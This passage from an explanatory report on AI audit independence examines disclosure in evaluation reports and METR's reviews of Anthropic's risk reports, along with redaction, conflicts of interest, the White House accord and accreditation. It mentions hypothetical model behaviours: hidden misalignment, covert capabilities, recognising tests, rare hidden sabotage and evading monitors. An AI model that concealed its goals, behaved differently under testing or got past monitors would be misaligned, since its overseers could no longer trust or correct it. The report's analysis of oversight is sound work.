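| Assumptions, such as what counts as good performance | 0.56 |
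| Access to the system, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity: who chose them, who paid, conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

The overall average was 0.86. Only three reports gave any information about integrity, mostly about contracts with the people hired to provide a human comparison. None stated when its findings would become obsolete.

Outside evaluators did no better than developers on integrity. Every report by METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute scored zero, and the only three reports to score above zero came from developers, Google and Cohere. Outside evaluators may be more independent, but readers of their reports could not check this.

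The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. A report that explained why it had no outside review could get full marks for review. The sample is also small, and practice may have changed since. But the rules often omit these topics too. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight call for disclosure about integrity and two about access and resources.

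Among other things, the checklist asks about "opinion shopping", where a company approaches several auditors and keeps the friendliest. The checklist is long, and Staufer and colleagues concede that filling it in takes time from people who have little to spare. Few readers of Tamarind's opinion need to know the auditor's cultural background. An auditor who has only an afternoon should spend it on the last two rows of the table.

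### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has repeatedly reviewed documents in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. METR's October 2026 review is a good test of the grades because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but was unimpressed by the case for it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) was low. It bases this on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway.

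Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as "relatively lightweight". They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. That let them assess the reasoning, but most of the facts underneath it were out of reach:

| Anthropic's claim | What a reader of the report can judge | What would take more access |
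|---|---|---|
| Strong covert capabilities are unlikely | Whether the tests sound hard enough | Running those tests, or harder ones |
| Severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely | Whether the supporting arguments add up | The models and training records |
| Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe | Whether the examples are convincing | Logs, and attempts to get past the monitors |
| Anthropic has considered enough threats | Whether an obvious one is missing | Incidents the report omits |

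The second row shows how much a reader can assess without access to the model. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, deliberately corrupted training, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Two of them support only the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Four modest arguments can together make a strong case if they could fail independently. But if the models recognise when they are being tested, the alignment results are weaker evidence, and so perhaps is the clean record of earlier models that passed similar tests.

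Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A made-up calculation shows why the reason matters. Treat the risk as the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, multiplied by the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe:

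| | Misaligned | Able to cause a catastrophe | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good alignment keeps the risk low | 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Weak capabilities keep the risk low | 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Good alignment, next model | 0.1% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Weak capabilities, next model | 10% | 50% | 1 in 20 |

The two cases look identical today, but after one big jump in capability, the risk in one is a hundred times the risk in the other. Agreeing that the risk is low because the models are weak therefore tells us very little about the risk from the next model. Anthropic's argument also relies on limited capabilities, so the two sides disagree about how strongly the other parts of the argument support its conclusion.

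The evidence Anthropic withheld from the public makes the case harder. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples in the internal report that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There may be good reasons to keep such examples private, since they could help someone evade the monitors, but anyone who read only the published version would have been more reassured than the reviewers were.

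They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a reviewer concludes "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 60% of the time when it isn't. A reader who began 80% sure that the risk was low should be about 86% sure after hearing that conclusion. If the reviewer concluded "low" in only 10% of the cases where the risk wasn't low, the reader could be about 97% sure.

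An audit opinion would grade "the risk was low" as supported but not confirmed. The claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely does not qualify as supported, because the review found the evidence so inadequate. Nobody contradicted the claim either, so it is best left undecided.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply. It commented on a draft, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes but kept all their conclusions. The company had already conceded some of their points, since its report lists ways it could be wrong, including that the model has stronger covert capabilities or recognizes tests more often than the company believes.

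METR had reached similar split verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several supporting claims weak. It relied partly on the weeks in which customers had used the model without a major incident, which are decent evidence against frequent, visible sabotage but poor evidence against rare or hidden sabotage. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. METR then published an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report, so a reviewer with no legal power can sometimes get a document corrected.

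### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Still, the power to veto weakens published reviews as evidence, because readers can't know how many others were blocked.

The terms had improved by November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing parts. METR also had far more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which it said was to avoid helping rival developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR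 again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Deeper access can therefore leave the public with a better-informed opinion but less ability to check it. Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable but wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own view and spot evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) instead defends letting evaluators see sensitive material and publish reasoned conclusions. That approach has merit when the evidence includes a method of getting past a security monitor, but nearly everything in an opinion on a hiring tool could be public.

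Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are socially close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

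METR's criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that METR isn't too friendly with the company, but they don't show that it has authority over the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss the supervisors.

Money raises the same difficulty. Anthropic's stated criteria exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. The announcement doesn't specify how much of Anthropic's share, if any, will go to Accenture. An audit card should state the amount, because a firm that hopes for years of such work has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. To its credit, Anthropic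 acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them.

The council is paying for the whole audit and wants to know about the system's faults, whereas the vendor wants a good result. But the council also has failures it would rather hide, such as the 310 unopened applications. The contract should therefore let the auditor choose the tests and publish unfavourable findings about either party, and should require any cuts to the report to be visible.

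### The White House accord and its gap

On 29 September 2026 the White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence, in which leading AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It also calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings and the company's response.

It doesn't specify who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai calls this a critical gap, since two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that designed its controls to check them. Another might agree a scope so narrow that it excludes the main dangers, and customers could mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

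Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, published methods and independent quality review. She also proposes accreditation where appropriate, meaning that an outside body checks that an audit firm is competent and impartial. Her firm sells accredited assurance and would gain if accreditation became the norm, but her description of the gap is accurate. Without a common standard, each company can decide for itself what "independent" means, as Anthropic has done with its criteria.

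### Accreditation and public funding

Accreditation would help most with audits like Tamarind's, because the skills they require already exist and an accrediting body could examine them. It could check that a firm knows how to draw a sample, sets its tolerance in advance and keeps its sales staff away from its auditors.

Accreditation would help much less with claims about catastrophic risk. If Cotra is right that the science is at an early stage, an accrediting body would have to certify people in methods that nobody has shown to work. Certification might then do harm by making guesses look like measurements. Readers could easily overlook METR's admission that it might not have detected a higher risk if the work had official approval.

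Desai herself raises the objection of cost: if assurance is too expensive, small developers will go without it and leave gaps in the market. In Tamarind's audit, for example, judging 2,700 applications at five minutes each takes 225 hours of experienced recruiters' time, not including any code review. Desai wants the requirements to match the risk. A published test could be enough for a tool that sorts holiday photos, but not for one that decides who gets a job interview.

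Public funding would deal with the conflict of interest more directly than accreditation. A government could charge developers a fee and choose the auditors itself, so that no auditor's income depended on pleasing the company. Banking offers a precedent, since the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is funded largely by fees from the banks it supervises. Public auditors can also have legal powers of access. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues noted that outsiders currently get access to companies' private models only by invitation.

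Public bodies such as the EU's evaluation unit and the Dutch audit office can examine only a few systems. Governments are also customers, as the Dutch probation service was, and may not want to hear that a system they bought doesn't work. A mixed arrangement seems the most workable for now. Public inspectors would audit the systems that can do the most damage, while hired auditors would audit the rest and disclose who chose them, who paid them and who could have stopped them from publishing.
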